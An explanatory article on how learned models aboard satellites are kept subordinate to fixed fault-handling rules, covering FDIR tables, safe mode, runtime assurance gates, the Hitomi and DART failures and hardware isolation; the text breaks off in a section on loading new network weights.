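# How onboard AI in satellites is subordinated to fixed rules, and why its outputs rarely act directly

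## Satellites, onboard software and the routes from a model's output to an action

Onboard AI in a satellite is machine-learning software that runs on the satellite's own computers rather than on the ground. It sorts images, checks the satellite's measurements of itself for signs of trouble, proposes what to do next and, in a few cases, steers. Engineers seldom let it act by itself. In most designs, its output is a suggestion, and fixed rules determine whether the satellite acts on it. Under these rules, which engineers also call deterministic or rules-based logic, each specified condition triggers a response that engineers chose in advance and can test.

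### The bus, the payload and the program that runs them

A satellite has two parts, the bus and the payload. The bus keeps the satellite working and pointed in the right direction. It includes the power supply, thermal control, communications, the main computer and attitude control (attitude is the direction the satellite faces). The payload is the instruments the satellite carries to do its job, such as a camera, and their electronics. A payload error usually loses some data, but the whole satellite can be lost if the bus stops charging its battery. Much of what follows depends on this difference.

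Flight software is the program on the main onboard computer that runs the bus and executes commands. Most of its work is routine, as the University of Hawaii textbook chapter *Typical Software* shows. The software switches heaters on, works out which way the solar panels should face, calculates thruster commands and chooses when to transmit. It also detects failures and responds to them, commonly by entering safe mode, a minimal state in which the satellite maintains power, temperature and radio contact and waits for the ground. All of this requires telemetry, the measurements a satellite records about itself, such as voltages, temperatures and rotation rates. Telemetry and commands typically travel over a shared message channel, and each program subscribes to the messages it needs. A program can therefore read the battery voltage without being able to control the battery.

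The onboard software works in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. To point the satellite, for example, it compares the sensors' estimate of the satellite's attitude, *y*, with the target attitude, *r*, to get the error, *e* = *r* − *y*. A control law turns *e* into commands for the reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. When a wheel speeds up, the satellite turns the other way. Then the sensors measure again.

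Several such loops are stacked on a satellite. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a human operator states what the mission needs and a planner picks the tasks. Guidance software turns each task into waypoints, other software turns the waypoints into position or attitude commands, and a low-level controller turns those commands into thrust or wheel speeds. Feedback passes back up through the layers. A learned model could in principle replace any of these layers, which is one reason the phrase "AI controls the satellite" is so vague.

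In its 2026 survey of small-spacecraft avionics, NASA treats deterministic and reliable processing as a basic requirement for flight software. It advises teams to keep mission-critical software as simple as possible, because more complex software takes more effort to verify. A neural network with thousands of parameters fits poorly in software written to that advice.

### Ninety minutes alone

A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about 100 minutes and, according to ESA's *Downlink delay* (2015), can generally send data down for 10 of them. Relay satellites can fill the gap, but at lower data rates. According to NASA's chapter on ground systems, current relays in low orbit carry 9.6 kilobits per second or less, while a small satellite can send 3 megabits per second or more directly to a ground station, about 300 times as much.

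A fault that starts just after a ground contact ends can go unseen for an hour and a half. The small satellite used in the experiments in *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) circles the Earth every 94 minutes and spends about 30% of each orbit in shadow, so it runs on its battery for about 28 minutes at a time. If its panels face the wrong way when it returns to sunlight, the battery keeps draining, possibly without anyone on the ground knowing.

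A satellite has to detect, locate and respond to some faults alone, using functions called fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). Conventional FDIR relies on preset thresholds, confirmation times and operator supervision. In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) say that this works for known failures but cannot anticipate slow degradation or unforeseen faults. This limitation creates the main opportunity for learned models on the satellite bus.

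Satellites can operate autonomously without AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise* (Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues, 2025) points out that large constellations increasingly assess close approaches and avoid them without human help, using classic deterministic algorithms. The main reason they don't use AI for this is a lack of training data, since nobody knows which of the many thousands of close approaches would have ended in a collision.

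### Three kinds of learned model

A learned model is a function whose behaviour comes from training on data. Three kinds matter most aboard satellites.

A classifier takes an input, usually an image, and assigns it a label. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026) describes CloudScout, a network that detects cloud in images so that the satellite can drop the spoiled ones before using bandwidth and energy to send them.

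An anomaly detector takes a stretch of telemetry and returns a score for how unusual it looks. Capelli and colleagues built one for a set of four reaction wheels. Each wheel supplies four streams of measurements, which makes 16 channels, and the detector looks at 16 consecutive samples at a time, so its input *X* is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. A neural network encodes the grid and then tries to rebuild it as *X̂*. Because the network trained only on normal data, it rebuilds normal windows well and strange ones badly, and the squared difference between *X* and *X̂* serves as the anomaly score. A threshold then turns the score into a 0 or a 1. The researchers set it so that fewer than one normal window in a thousand produces a false alarm. (That last step, comparing a number with a limit, is already a fixed rule.)

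A learned controller produces a command, such as a wheel torque or a pointing direction. Engineers commonly train one by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions in simulation thousands to millions of times and a reward function scores the results. The networks are small, usually with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

They also note that a trained controller is typically static and deterministic, meaning that the same observation always yields the same action. The term can cause confusion because engineers also use "deterministic" to describe fixed rules. A frozen network is repeatable, but no engineer chose its response to any particular observation, and the only general way to find that response is to run the network. Methods for proving properties of neural networks mathematically exist, but Hobbs and colleagues judge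 them impractical for complex spacecraft control because they work only for small state spaces and short time horizons.

### Four routes from output to effect

What a model computes and what then happens to the satellite are separate matters. The connection between them takes one of four forms.

The mildest route is a report to the ground. The output goes into a file or into telemetry, and people read it after the next contact. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) describes a reinforcement-learning agent set up this way for a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard cube-shaped units. The agent reads summarised telemetry and picks one of three actions: Drift (cancel any queued tasks), Charge (turn the panels to the Sun) or Desaturate (slow down reaction wheels that have built up too much speed). The software only logs the choice. Engineers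 call this shadow mode, in which a system runs on live data in flight but its outputs are never executed. The caution was sensible, because when Whitney and Melville tested the agent on a range of battery levels and wheel speeds, it kept choosing Drift whatever the inputs, even after a second, harder round of training.

Another route is to send the output to the fault-handling rules as an event. If the anomaly detector flags a reaction wheel, the flag joins the ordinary limit checks as an input to FDIR. A rule might require the flag to persist over several windows, and the motor current to be out of range as well, before the satellite switches to a spare wheel. The model helps trigger a response that engineers wrote. The extra conditions help prevent false alarms from causing a switch. A detector that scored one window a minute and stayed just inside the limit of one false alarm in a thousand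 windows could still raise a false flag about every 17 hours.

A model can also make a request that must pass a gate, which is any fixed check between a learned model's output and its effect. In a case study by Hobbs and colleagues, a sensor may point no closer than 45 degrees to the Sun. If a learned controller requested a direction 30 degrees from the Sun, a gate with that limit could block the request or replace it with a direction that satisfies the limit. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) describes an architecture built around this step, which so far exists only in simulation. The learned part emits "candidate decisions", and a separate layer of rules turns them into "verified commands". A gate that continuously monitors state and commands during operation is usually called runtime assurance.

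In the last route, the model's output takes effect directly, with no check in between. A cloud filter that deletes images works this way if nothing reviews its decisions. So does a model that chooses which data the satellite sends to the ground first, which Frakes and colleagues give as an example of AI and autonomy together.

Direct effects can be harmful even when they touch only payload data. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers a satellite that photographs disasters and can send down only a fraction of its images, which an onboard filter selects. Conditions in orbit drift away from the training data, for example when the season changes or the satellite photographs a new region or an unfamiliar kind of damage. The filter may then give low scores to important images, or high scores to so many unimportant ones that they crowd the others out. Either way, the ground receives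 the wrong images, even though the bus is healthy. The missing images are the ones that would have shown engineers that the filter was failing, and engineers would also need them to retrain it.

Under the proposed remedy, the satellite always keeps a sample of images that the model had no part in choosing. Fixed policies govern the irreversible disposal of data, so the model's output no longer deletes data directly and is treated only as a request for deletion.

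The route from a model's output to an action depends on the system around the model. The same cloud classifier's output could be used to label a photograph for people on the ground, request a second one, or delete the first. Whitney and Melville plan to move a single agent from one route to another as trust in it grows. It would first recommend actions, each needing a human's approval, and later act alone within types of action that humans had approved beforehand. They expect the boundary between these stages to blur, with operators handing over some categories of decision and keeping the rest.

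### What "beneath" means

Diagrams of these systems often put the learned model near the top because it issues a broad request and the layers below work out the details. In Whitney and Melville's design, the single word Charge stands for a short program: choose a rotation rate, determine the current attitude, find the Sun with a sensor, and turn the panels towards it. This layout can mislead readers who take it for a chain of command into thinking that the network is in charge of the flight software.

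Position in the drawing shows only which part fills in details for which. The part with authority is the one whose output takes effect when two parts disagree, and a thought experiment can usually identify it. Suppose the agent outputs Drift while the battery is nearly empty, but a fixed rule requires the panels to face the Sun below a certain charge. If the satellite turns to the Sun, the agent ranks beneath the rule, even if its box is higher in the drawing. An agent in shadow mode ranks beneath everything, because its outputs cannot move the satellite.

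Flight software routinely rejects commands, so it needs no special mechanism to reject a request from a learned model. *Command & Data Handling, Firmware & Software*, a set of slides from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), lists a history of requested commands and counts of accepted and rejected ones among the records a satellite should keep.

A satellite's AI may rank below much simpler software. In the design by Geng and colleagues, an AI agent diagnoses problems, consults a memory of earlier episodes and proposes what to do, while simple deterministic policies keep authority over resources, irreversible disposal of data and the activation of new models. Subordination can also be partial, leaving a model free to act within set limits but not outside them. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025), which reports on a research programme in neural-network control of satellites, defines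 an autonomous system as one that achieves its goals "within delegated and bounded authority" while operating independently of external control.

Fixed rules that override an onboard model are a limited safeguard because they can reject only what somebody thought to specify. For example, an agent that always chooses Drift breaks no rule about battery charge until the charge is low. Until then, the satellite carries out each choice and gets nothing done.

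### Which route for which decision

Designers of a satellite that carries a learned model choose which of the four routes to use for each decision. Lupu and colleagues list 14 missions, launched between 1998 and early 2025, that carried machine learning or earlier forms of AI, and most of the entries concern images or other payload data. Air Force Materiel Command's *AI in Space* (2026) describes a recent shift from AI that manages sensors and payloads to AI that directly commands a spacecraft's orientation.

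Hobbs and colleagues suggest that experiments on the satellite bus began with orientation because training is simpler with rotation's three degrees of freedom than with the six of full motion, and because testing is safer. A satellite that points the wrong way may lose its radio link or the sunlight on its panels, but the researchers consider those risks manageable compared with the risks of moving it along a wrong path.

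The harm a mistake could do explains much of this, but the division between payload and bus matches that harm only roughly. A payload error that deletes a photograph of a flood is permanent, while a bus error that turns the satellite the wrong way can often be reversed. Timing also matters, because a report to the ground may wait 90 minutes for someone to read it, and a reaction wheel needs its next command much sooner.

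## The fixed rules that detect faults and put a satellite into safe mode

Most of a satellite's fault-handling rules are rows in a table. Each row lists a measurement, the range engineers consider acceptable, and a command the satellite carries out if the measurement leaves that range. This is the conventional form of fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), and a learned model on the satellite bus has to be designed around it.

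In Europe, the layout of the table follows the Packet Utilization Standard (ECSS, 2016), published by the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes common rules for European space projects. The standard defines the messages that pass between a satellite and the ground, and the onboard services that monitor measurements and respond to faults. *Machine Learning-based vs Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2024) describes FDIR built on this standard as the state of the art for missions now flying.

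ECSS (2024) released a draft revision of the standard for public review, and *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (Bourdoux, Mevi and Peña Hidalgo, 2025) still described the update as upcoming in October 2025. That same month, ECSS (2025) reissued a companion standard on operating satellites, partly because early versions of both standards were already so widely used.

### From a sample to a stored response

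Each rule applies to a parameter, which is one numbered item of telemetry, such as the temperature of a reaction wheel. The monitoring software samples the parameter at fixed intervals and applies one of three checks. A limit check passes if the value is between a low and a high limit, inclusive. An expected-value check, which suits switches and status flags, passes if selected bits of the parameter match a stored pattern. A delta check, which ECSS makes optional, passes if the change between consecutive samples, averaged over a set number of changes, stays between two thresholds.

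Some readings are meaningful only at certain times. For example, a wheel that is switched off has zero speed, which should not trigger an alarm. A rule can therefore have a validity condition, a test of another parameter, and the software skips the check whenever that test fails.

A single bad reading usually has no effect, because each rule has a repetition number, *N*, and the parameter's recorded status changes only after *N* checks in a row give the same result. This guards against radiation and electrical noise, which can corrupt individual readings. If one reading in a thousand were wrong, and the errors were independent, three given readings in a row would all be wrong about once in a billion times. A broken sensor, however, can give a wrong reading every time. With a sample every *T* seconds, confirmation delays the status change until between (*N* − 1)*T* and *NT* seconds after the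 value crosses the limit.

A change of status can raise an event. The event report carries an identifier and one of four severity levels, from "informative" to "high severity". Other onboard software can read the report immediately, and the satellite sends it to the ground at the next opportunity.

The last step uses a second table, which pairs events with commands. When a listed event occurs, the software must release the matching command immediately, and no onboard system compares alternatives first. The command can reconfigure hardware directly or start a longer stored procedure. It is in effect a conditional order that an operator gave months earlier. ECSS calls the service an extension of monitoring and control from the ground, and it attributes the released command to whoever loaded the pair into the table.

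Operators can turn off the reports for a particular event, for example to save processing, but this also disables every onboard response that depends on those reports. A newly loaded monitoring rule starts out disabled, so someone has to remember to enable it.

### One rule written out

Here is a complete rule in this style, with invented but plausible numbers for a satellite that has four reaction wheels and needs three to point.

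| Part of the rule | Setting (invented) |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Bearing temperature of wheel 2 |
| Validity condition | Wheel 2 power status is ON |
| Monitoring interval | 10 seconds |
| Check | Limit check, −15 °C to 65 °C |
| Repetition number | 6 |
| Event | "Wheel 2 too hot", medium severity |
| Response | Stored procedure: set wheel 2's torque to zero, switch it off, start spare wheel 4, steer with wheels 1, 3 and 4 |

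Suppose friction in the bearing rises and the temperature readings go 64, 66, 67, 64 °C. Nothing happens, because the fourth reading breaks the run above 65 °C. Later the temperature rises above that limit and stays there. On the sixth high reading, 50 seconds after the first, the status changes from "within limits" to "above high limit". The software sends the event and the procedure starts. Once wheel 2 is off, the validity condition fails and the software stops checking the wheel's temperature.

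An engineer can test all of this in an afternoon by checking that a reading of exactly 65 °C passes, five readings of 66 °C trigger nothing, and a sixth starts the spare wheel. Nobody can write such a short list of tests for a neural network that takes in 16 channels of telemetry.

The rule cannot distinguish a hot wheel from a faulty temperature sensor, so if the sensor fails and reads 90 °C, the satellite takes a healthy wheel out of service. ECSS offers a partial remedy called functional monitoring, which groups several checks and raises an event only when a minimum number of them fail at once. For the wheel, the group might check temperature, motor current and speed error, and raise an event only when at least two of these checks fail.

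NASA's open-source flight software, the core Flight System, has a similar chain under different names. Its Limit Checker application compares telemetry with preset thresholds, issues an event message and can start a stored script. NASA's *Stored Command Application version 3.0* describes the separate application that runs the script.

NOS3's *Scenario*, a 2025 tutorial for a simulator that runs this software, works through an example in which a science instrument keeps locking up in orbit. The engineers define one "watchpoint" that is true when the satellite is in science mode and another that is true when the instrument reports a fault. Once per second, the software evaluates an "actionpoint" that combines the two with a logical AND. When both are true, a script disables the instrument's software, cuts the instrument's power and restarts the flight software in safe mode. An actionpoint can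 combine watchpoints with any mixture of AND, OR and NOT, so engineers can write more specific conditions than they can with ECSS, which counts failed checks.

The tutorial also shows that such a rule can restart the satellite repeatedly if the instrument is still broken after the first restart. The engineers therefore leave the rule disabled in safe mode and enable it only on entry to science mode. A less visible danger is that a watchpoint finds its data by byte position. In the example it reads the byte at position 29 of a message, and if an engineer typed 28 instead, the rule would monitor the wrong data.

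### Escalation and safe mode

Replacing a failed wheel with a spare is a response at the level of a single unit, and it may barely affect the mission. If the swap does not fix the problem, the response moves up to the subsystem. In the invented example, if the pointing error stayed above 2 degrees for three minutes after the spare wheel started, another rule might switch to the backup attitude-control computer, or stop using the wheels and hold the satellite steady with thrusters. The highest level of rules covers the whole satellite. These rules monitor a few quantities that almost any serious fault will eventually disturb, such as battery charge and the direction of the Sun, and they trigger safe mode.

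Delays are usually longer at higher levels of response, so that a less disruptive response has time to work before a more disruptive one begins. Engineers can also set two pairs of limits on one parameter, a narrow pair for a warning and a wider pair for danger. Some designs skip levels on purpose. The NOS3 rule takes the drastic step of restarting an entire satellite when one instrument locks up, because in that scenario the instrument is the satellite's only purpose.

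When a satellite enters safe mode, it switches off its instruments and other nonessential equipment. It must first regain control of its attitude, because a tumbling satellite can overheat, freeze or run down its battery. It then turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits for commands, usually through an antenna that works in nearly any direction.

The details of safe mode differ between satellites. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the Japanese space agency JAXA's investigation into the loss of its X-ray observatory Hitomi, describes one version. The satellite switches to its backup gyroscopes, Sun sensor, control computer and thrusters, then fires the thrusters to remove any rotation faster than 0.08 degrees per second. It looks for the Sun and, if it does not find it, rotates about each of its three axes in turn. Once it finds the Sun, it points its panels there, spins at 0.25 degrees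 per second to save propellant, and waits.

Safe mode can be seen as a crude form of runtime assurance. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that passes safe commands through and modifies unsafe ones, whereas safe mode discards the whole plan.

One common trigger for safe mode is a command-loss timer, which doesn't rely on any measurement. It counts down from a set period, perhaps several days, and restarts whenever the satellite receives a command from the ground. If it reaches zero, the software is programmed to treat the satellite as unable to receive, and it switches to the backup radio, enters safe mode or does both. This catches a fault that limits on telemetry could miss, since the voltage and temperature of a receiver tuned to the wrong frequency may be normal. However, operators have to send commands regularly,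 or a healthy satellite will respond as though its radio had failed.

### Stopping or carrying on

Safe mode protects the satellite but interrupts its mission. NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter entered it on 26 August 2009 and stayed there until 8 December. New Horizons entered it ten days before its closest approach to Pluto, after nine years of travel, and lost some scientific data. Stopping can also be more dangerous than continuing. Controllers suppressed safe mode while the Cassini spacecraft fired its engine to enter orbit around Saturn, because if it had shut down halfway through, it would have flown past the planet undamaged.

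Engineers call the two policies fail-safe and fail-operational. A fail-operational design uses spare components and fault-tolerant software to keep the mission going through a fault. The right choice depends on how much an hour of lost work matters compared with a small added risk of losing the whole mission, which testing cannot determine.

The stated principle of Hitomi's designers was to avoid unnecessary moves into safe mode, because each one would reduce observing time. JAXA later judged the requirements unbalanced, with detail about good observing conditions but little about safety and reliability.

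### Faults that stay inside the limits

A limit check responds only to values outside its range, so it misses faults that keep every value inside, such as a sensor frozen at a normal reading. Gallon and colleagues studied this problem for the accelerometers and rotation sensors of a proposed asteroid explorer, where a sensor can stick at its last value or jump to a random one, on one axis or all three. They point out that conventional rules often detect such faults only after the effects have spread to the subsystem or the whole satellite, when recovery has to be more drastic. The satellite may then spend a day in safe mode because of a frozen sensor that a neighbouring one could have replaced in seconds.

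A delta check is poor at detecting a frozen value, because the value changes by zero, and zero lies between a low and a high threshold such as −5 and +5. Engineers could set the thresholds to exclude zero, but then a healthy sensor on a steady satellite would set off the alarm. Noise can also make a stuck reading jitter, so that even a test for zero change misses it.

The rules are also poor at catching slow drift. If bearing wear raises the temperature of the wheel in the earlier example from 40 °C by a tenth of a degree per day, the rule will not trigger for 250 days. A delta check won't catch the drift either, because the temperature rises only about a hundred-thousandth of a degree between samples taken every 10 seconds. People on the ground can see the trend if they plot months of telemetry.

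Faults that show up only as an odd combination of normal readings are even harder to detect. It is normal for a solar panel to produce no current in the Earth's shadow, and for the computed attitude to have the panel facing the Sun. If both occur in daylight, something is badly wrong, yet each reading passes its own check. Functional monitoring does not help, because it counts failed checks. Engineers can write a rule for this pair using a validity condition or an actionpoint, but 1,000 parameters make 499,500 pairs, and somebody has to think of the right one beforehand. Learned detectors appeal to engineers largely because they can detect some of these faults without anyone specifying the combinations in advance.

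### About 1,100 manoeuvres a day

Despite these gaps, operators already let fixed rules move satellites without human approval. The largest example is Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation. When another object is expected to pass close by, software estimates the probability of a collision, and if it exceeds a threshold, the satellite changes its orbit slightly. The algorithms are classic deterministic ones, as Frakes and colleagues noted of large constellations in general.

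SpaceX reports its total number of avoidance manoeuvres to the US Federal Communications Commission twice a year. According to Space.com's article *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, the latest total was 207,152 from December 2025 to May 2026, or about 1,140 a day, up from 148,696 in the previous six months.

The growth is hard to interpret, because SpaceX sets the collision probability that triggers a manoeuvre and has changed it. De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* reports 144,404 manoeuvres for the six months to the end of May 2025, and notes that the company lowered its threshold during that period. A lower threshold means more manoeuvres even if nothing in orbit has changed. In one of its reports to the regulator, SpaceX describes its threshold as about two orders of magnitude more sensitive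 than the industry standard. Operators have commonly used a probability of about one in 10,000, so Starlink's would be around one in a million. At a threshold this low, nearly all of the manoeuvres respond to close approaches that would not have ended in a collision.

(The company's own figures do not quite agree. Privett, in *Reply To*, a post on an astronomy forum, quotes a SpaceX securities filing that claims over 1,000 automated manoeuvres per day in 2025. The reports to the regulator work out at around 800.)

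Starlink is good evidence that a simple rule can work for serious decisions on a huge scale. But the rule needs good data about where everything is. According to de Selding, in *SpaceX*, the company complains that some operators report wrong positions for their satellites and others report none. If a position is wrong, the software can correctly compare the resulting probability with a threshold and still get a useless answer.

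### Hitomi: the rotation that was not there

Hitomi broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. It had no learned model in its control loop. JAXA reconstructed the sequence of events from telemetry and simulation because the first steps happened while the satellite was out of contact with the ground.

The satellite worked out where it was pointing by combining gyroscope readings of how fast it was turning with attitude measurements from a star tracker, a camera that recognises patterns of stars. Gyroscopes have a small steady error, or bias, so the software computed the rotation rate as *ω* = *g* − *b*, where *g* is the gyroscope reading and *b* the estimated bias. It used star tracker data to keep *b* accurate.

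At about 04:10 Japanese time, after a planned turn towards a new target, the software restarted this estimate. The designers had tuned it to settle quickly so observations could begin sooner, but this also made *b* jump to a large value at each restart before the star tracker's data corrected it. This time the tracker lost its lock on the stars almost at once, and *b* stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour.

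Hitomi was not rotating, but with *g* near zero and *b* at 21.7, the computed rate was about −21.7 degrees per hour. The controller used the reaction wheels to cancel this apparent rotation, which made the satellite start rotating. Once it was turning at 21.7 degrees per hour, the computed rate was zero.

The star tracker recovered within about four minutes and was then the only instrument measuring the attitude correctly. The software discarded its data because a fixed rule excluded any tracker reading that differed from the computed attitude by more than 1 degree. The designers had chosen this rule because they considered the tracker occasionally noisy and the gyroscopes fairly accurate. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the gap passed 1 degree in less than three minutes, before the tracker had recovered.

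Hitomi was designed to enter safe mode if its solar panels pointed too far from the Sun. But the software calculated that angle from the satellite's computed attitude, which wrongly showed it still on target. A Sun sensor on board could have exposed the error, but the designers had left it out of this decision because it was accurate only within 20 degrees of the Sun, while normal observing allowed 30, and they did not want false alarms to interrupt observations. They had also discussed an automatic alarm for when star-tracker data went unused, but decided that people on the ground could handle the problem. JAXA found that the project had not adequately communicated the procedure for doing so.

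So the satellite kept turning for almost six hours. Telemetry from three ground contacts, starting at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52, shows the wrong attitude, and two of the three also show low power. By the last contact, the panels were about 123 degrees from their correct position. The magnetic coils that normally remove excess momentum from the wheels could not work properly with a false attitude, so the momentum built up towards its limit of 120 newton-metre-seconds.

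Soon after the last contact, the stored momentum passed the limit of 120. As designed, the software treated this as a failure of wheel control and put Hitomi into the thruster-based safe mode described earlier, which should have saved the satellite.

The thruster settings were wrong. A contractor had calculated new ones on 25 February because the satellite was about to extend a long boom that would change its balance. An operator uploaded them on 28 February, after the extension. The settings form a matrix that converts a requested torque into thruster firing times. One software tool produced some of the numbers with minus signs, but the next tool required positive values. The operator, who was doing this task for the first time and without a manual, left the minus signs in. Nobody ran the simulation that would have shown the result.

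JAXA gives a simplified version of the arithmetic for four thrusters. To save fuel, the software subtracts the smallest firing time from all four.

| Thruster | Request +100 about Z | Request −100, correct matrix | Request −100, wrong signs | After subtracting the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

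When safe mode commanded a turn in one direction, the thrusters turned the satellite in the other, speeding up the rotation that safe mode was meant to stop. JAXA estimates that the solar panels would break off at a rotation rate of around 150 degrees per second, and the boom at a somewhat lower rate. Both broke off at about 10:40.

Most of the individual choices had a sensible reason. The most damaging omission was probably the Sun sensor. JAXA's example of a proper design is a satellite whose wide-view sensor triggers safe mode once the Sun is more than 30 degrees off. Here, that trigger would have led to a different safe mode, which used the wheels, reset the bias and did not use the thrusters. Without it, the satellite did not enter safe mode until it reached the momentum limit, which led directly to the bad settings.

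### DART: a collision 130 metres away

DART was a NASA spacecraft built to show that one satellite could approach another without help. (It is not the DART that hit an asteroid in 2022.) Its target in April 2005 was MUBLCOM, a working communications satellite. DART followed pre-programmed logic throughout and could not receive commands from the ground, which its builders considered in keeping with a demonstration of autonomy. Operators saw that it was using far too much fuel but could not intervene.

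NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the fuel problem to a reset rule. The navigation software kept a running estimate of position and speed and compared it with measurements. If the two differed too much, it discarded the estimate and started again from its main GPS receiver. But the receiver's velocity was always off by about 0.6 metres per second, an error that adds up to 108 metres over three minutes if uncorrected. The new estimate drifted away from the measurements until the software reset again, about once every three minutes for the whole mission. Each time, the thrusters fired to correct errors that were not real.

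The team knew about the velocity error but never installed the fix. Most did not know that the navigation software used the velocity measurement. The simulated receiver in the preflight tests measured velocity perfectly, so the tests could not reveal the loop. A late change to another setting made the software give too much weight to its own estimate, and schedule pressure kept the team from testing that change properly. NASA found that the original setting would have broken the loop.

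The collision also depended on a rule about when DART could measure its distance from the target. Its close-range sensor could measure both direction and distance, but the software would switch on the distance measurement only after the spacecraft passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, located 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. It kept receiving increasingly accurate directions to the target but no reliable distance, which put it on course to hit MUBLCOM directly.

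DART also had collision-avoidance logic, which activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact but did not prevent it. The logic took its position and speed from the same navigation software that was steering the spacecraft, and these inputs gave little indication that more action was needed. At the moment of collision, the software placed DART 130 metres from MUBLCOM and moving away at 0.3 metres per second, when it was actually closing at 1.5 metres per second.

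Just under four minutes later, DART began its planned retirement because its software had calculated that the fuel was nearly gone. This calculation was also wrong, as about 30% of the fuel remained. MUBLCOM survived the collision, and an automatic reset brought it back into service.

The investigators found that the team's fault analysis had covered navigation equipment that failed completely, but not equipment that kept working and gave poor data. They recommended that future spacecraft of this kind detect possible collisions independently of their main navigation sensors. Hitomi's unused Sun sensor also shows why fault checks need independent measurements. A gate on a learned controller needs them too, because if it relies on the same faulty estimate of position or attitude as the controller, it can approve a dangerous command without breaking any of its rules.

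## How the learned model is kept apart from the flight computer

A gate protects a satellite only if a failing model cannot get around it. If a neural network runs on the main computer as part of the flight software, a bug in the code that runs it could overwrite the fault-handling tables in memory, or use so much processor time that the limit checks run late, even if the rules ignore the network's output. Engineers therefore try to let the model affect the bus only through a short message that the flight software can refuse.

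### A separate computer with its switch on the bus side

The simplest arrangement gives the model its own computer in the payload. This suits the hardware because the chips that run neural networks quickly are mostly commercial, while main computers often use slower processors built to withstand radiation. *Towards Employing FPGA and ASIP Acceleration to Enable Onboard AI/ML* (Leon, Lentaris and colleagues, 2025) describes a payload computer that uses both kinds. A commercial AI chip runs the heaviest calculations, a commercial reprogrammable chip handles data from the instruments, and a space-grade processor supervises both. If a commercial chip fails, the supervisor restarts it. If the failure is permanent, the supervisor stores and routes the data itself, more slowly, so the images aren't lost. Cheaper missions could omit the space-grade processor, but they would need something else to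 restart failed chips.

A supervisor needs little computing power. ESA (2025) funded a design based on the ATmegaS128, a microcontroller far too small to run most of the networks it might supervise. The ScOSA computer from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) also mixes hardened and commercial processors. According to DLR's *Testing software for a new computer system* (2022), ScOSA's software moves programs off a faulty processor, restarts that processor and brings it back into the system.

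Supervisors commonly detect a stopped program with a watchdog timer. It works like the command-loss timer, except that the program must restart the count itself, for example every 10 seconds. If the program crashes or gets stuck, the count runs out and the watchdog resets the computer. A reset does not clear every fault. A particle of radiation can cause a latch-up, a kind of short circuit inside a chip that lasts until the power is cut. The switch for the payload's power therefore belongs on the bus side, where the payload computer cannot override it. Cutting the power also stops a payload from flooding a shared data line with messages.

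OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite launched in 2019 to test experimental software, depended on this separation. The bus had its own main computer, and the experiments ran on a different processor in the payload. eoPortal's *OPS-SAT (Operations nanoSatellite)* lists design rules including that the satellite had to be safe even without the processor running, and that the ground had to be able to recover any unit. According to ESA's *OPS-SAT*, this robustness was meant to give flight controllers the confidence to upload control software from outsiders.

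### Partitions on a shared processor

Where a second computer would take too much power or space, engineers can divide one processor into partitions. *HERMES* (2023) describes these as virtual computers isolated from one another. A program called a hypervisor keeps them apart, and XtratuM is a common choice for spacecraft.

*Virtualizing Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2021) puts XtratuM at about 9,000 lines of code, which is small enough to check thoroughly. Engineers fix each partition's resources in a configuration file before building the software, so a partition cannot get more memory in flight. The hypervisor runs the partitions on a fixed repeating schedule. In a 100-millisecond cycle, for instance, the flight software might get the first 60 milliseconds and the model the next 30. If the model hangs, it loses only its own 30 milliseconds, and the flight software still starts on time.

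Sharing an AI accelerator weakens this guarantee. *A RISC-V Multicore and GPU SoC Platform with a Qualifiable Software Stack* (Solé i Bonet, Wolf and Kosmidis, 2025) describes a prototype in which the main processor and a graphics processor have separate memories, so neither can corrupt the other's. Partitions take turns on the graphics processor, and a manager partition grants access to one at a time. The researchers ran a cloud detector and a ship detector at once. In most combinations each took 1.05 to 1.2 times as long as it did alone, but when both needed the graphics processor, the cloud detector took more than five times as long because it had to wait its turn. That delay may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but it would be dangerous for a controller that has to produce a wheel command every second.

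A lighter option is to run the model as a separate process under an ordinary operating system. *The On-board AI Research Platform* (Marshall, 2023) notes that NASA's core Flight System does not isolate its applications this way. NASA's OnAIR software adds this isolation by running AI code in its own process, which reaches the flight software's message channel through an adapter. *The Onboard Artificial Intelligence Research (OnAIR) Platform* (Gizzi, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) reports that OnAIR has since run in an experimental flight payload. The separate process protects the flight software's memory, but a list of permitted requests is still needed to limit which messages the AI code can send.

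### Loading new weights

Engineers often want to replace a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, after launch. A bad weights file is most dangerous at startup. If the computer loads it automatically and the file crashes the program, the computer restarts, loads the same file and crashes again, much like the restarting satellite in the NOS3 tutorial.

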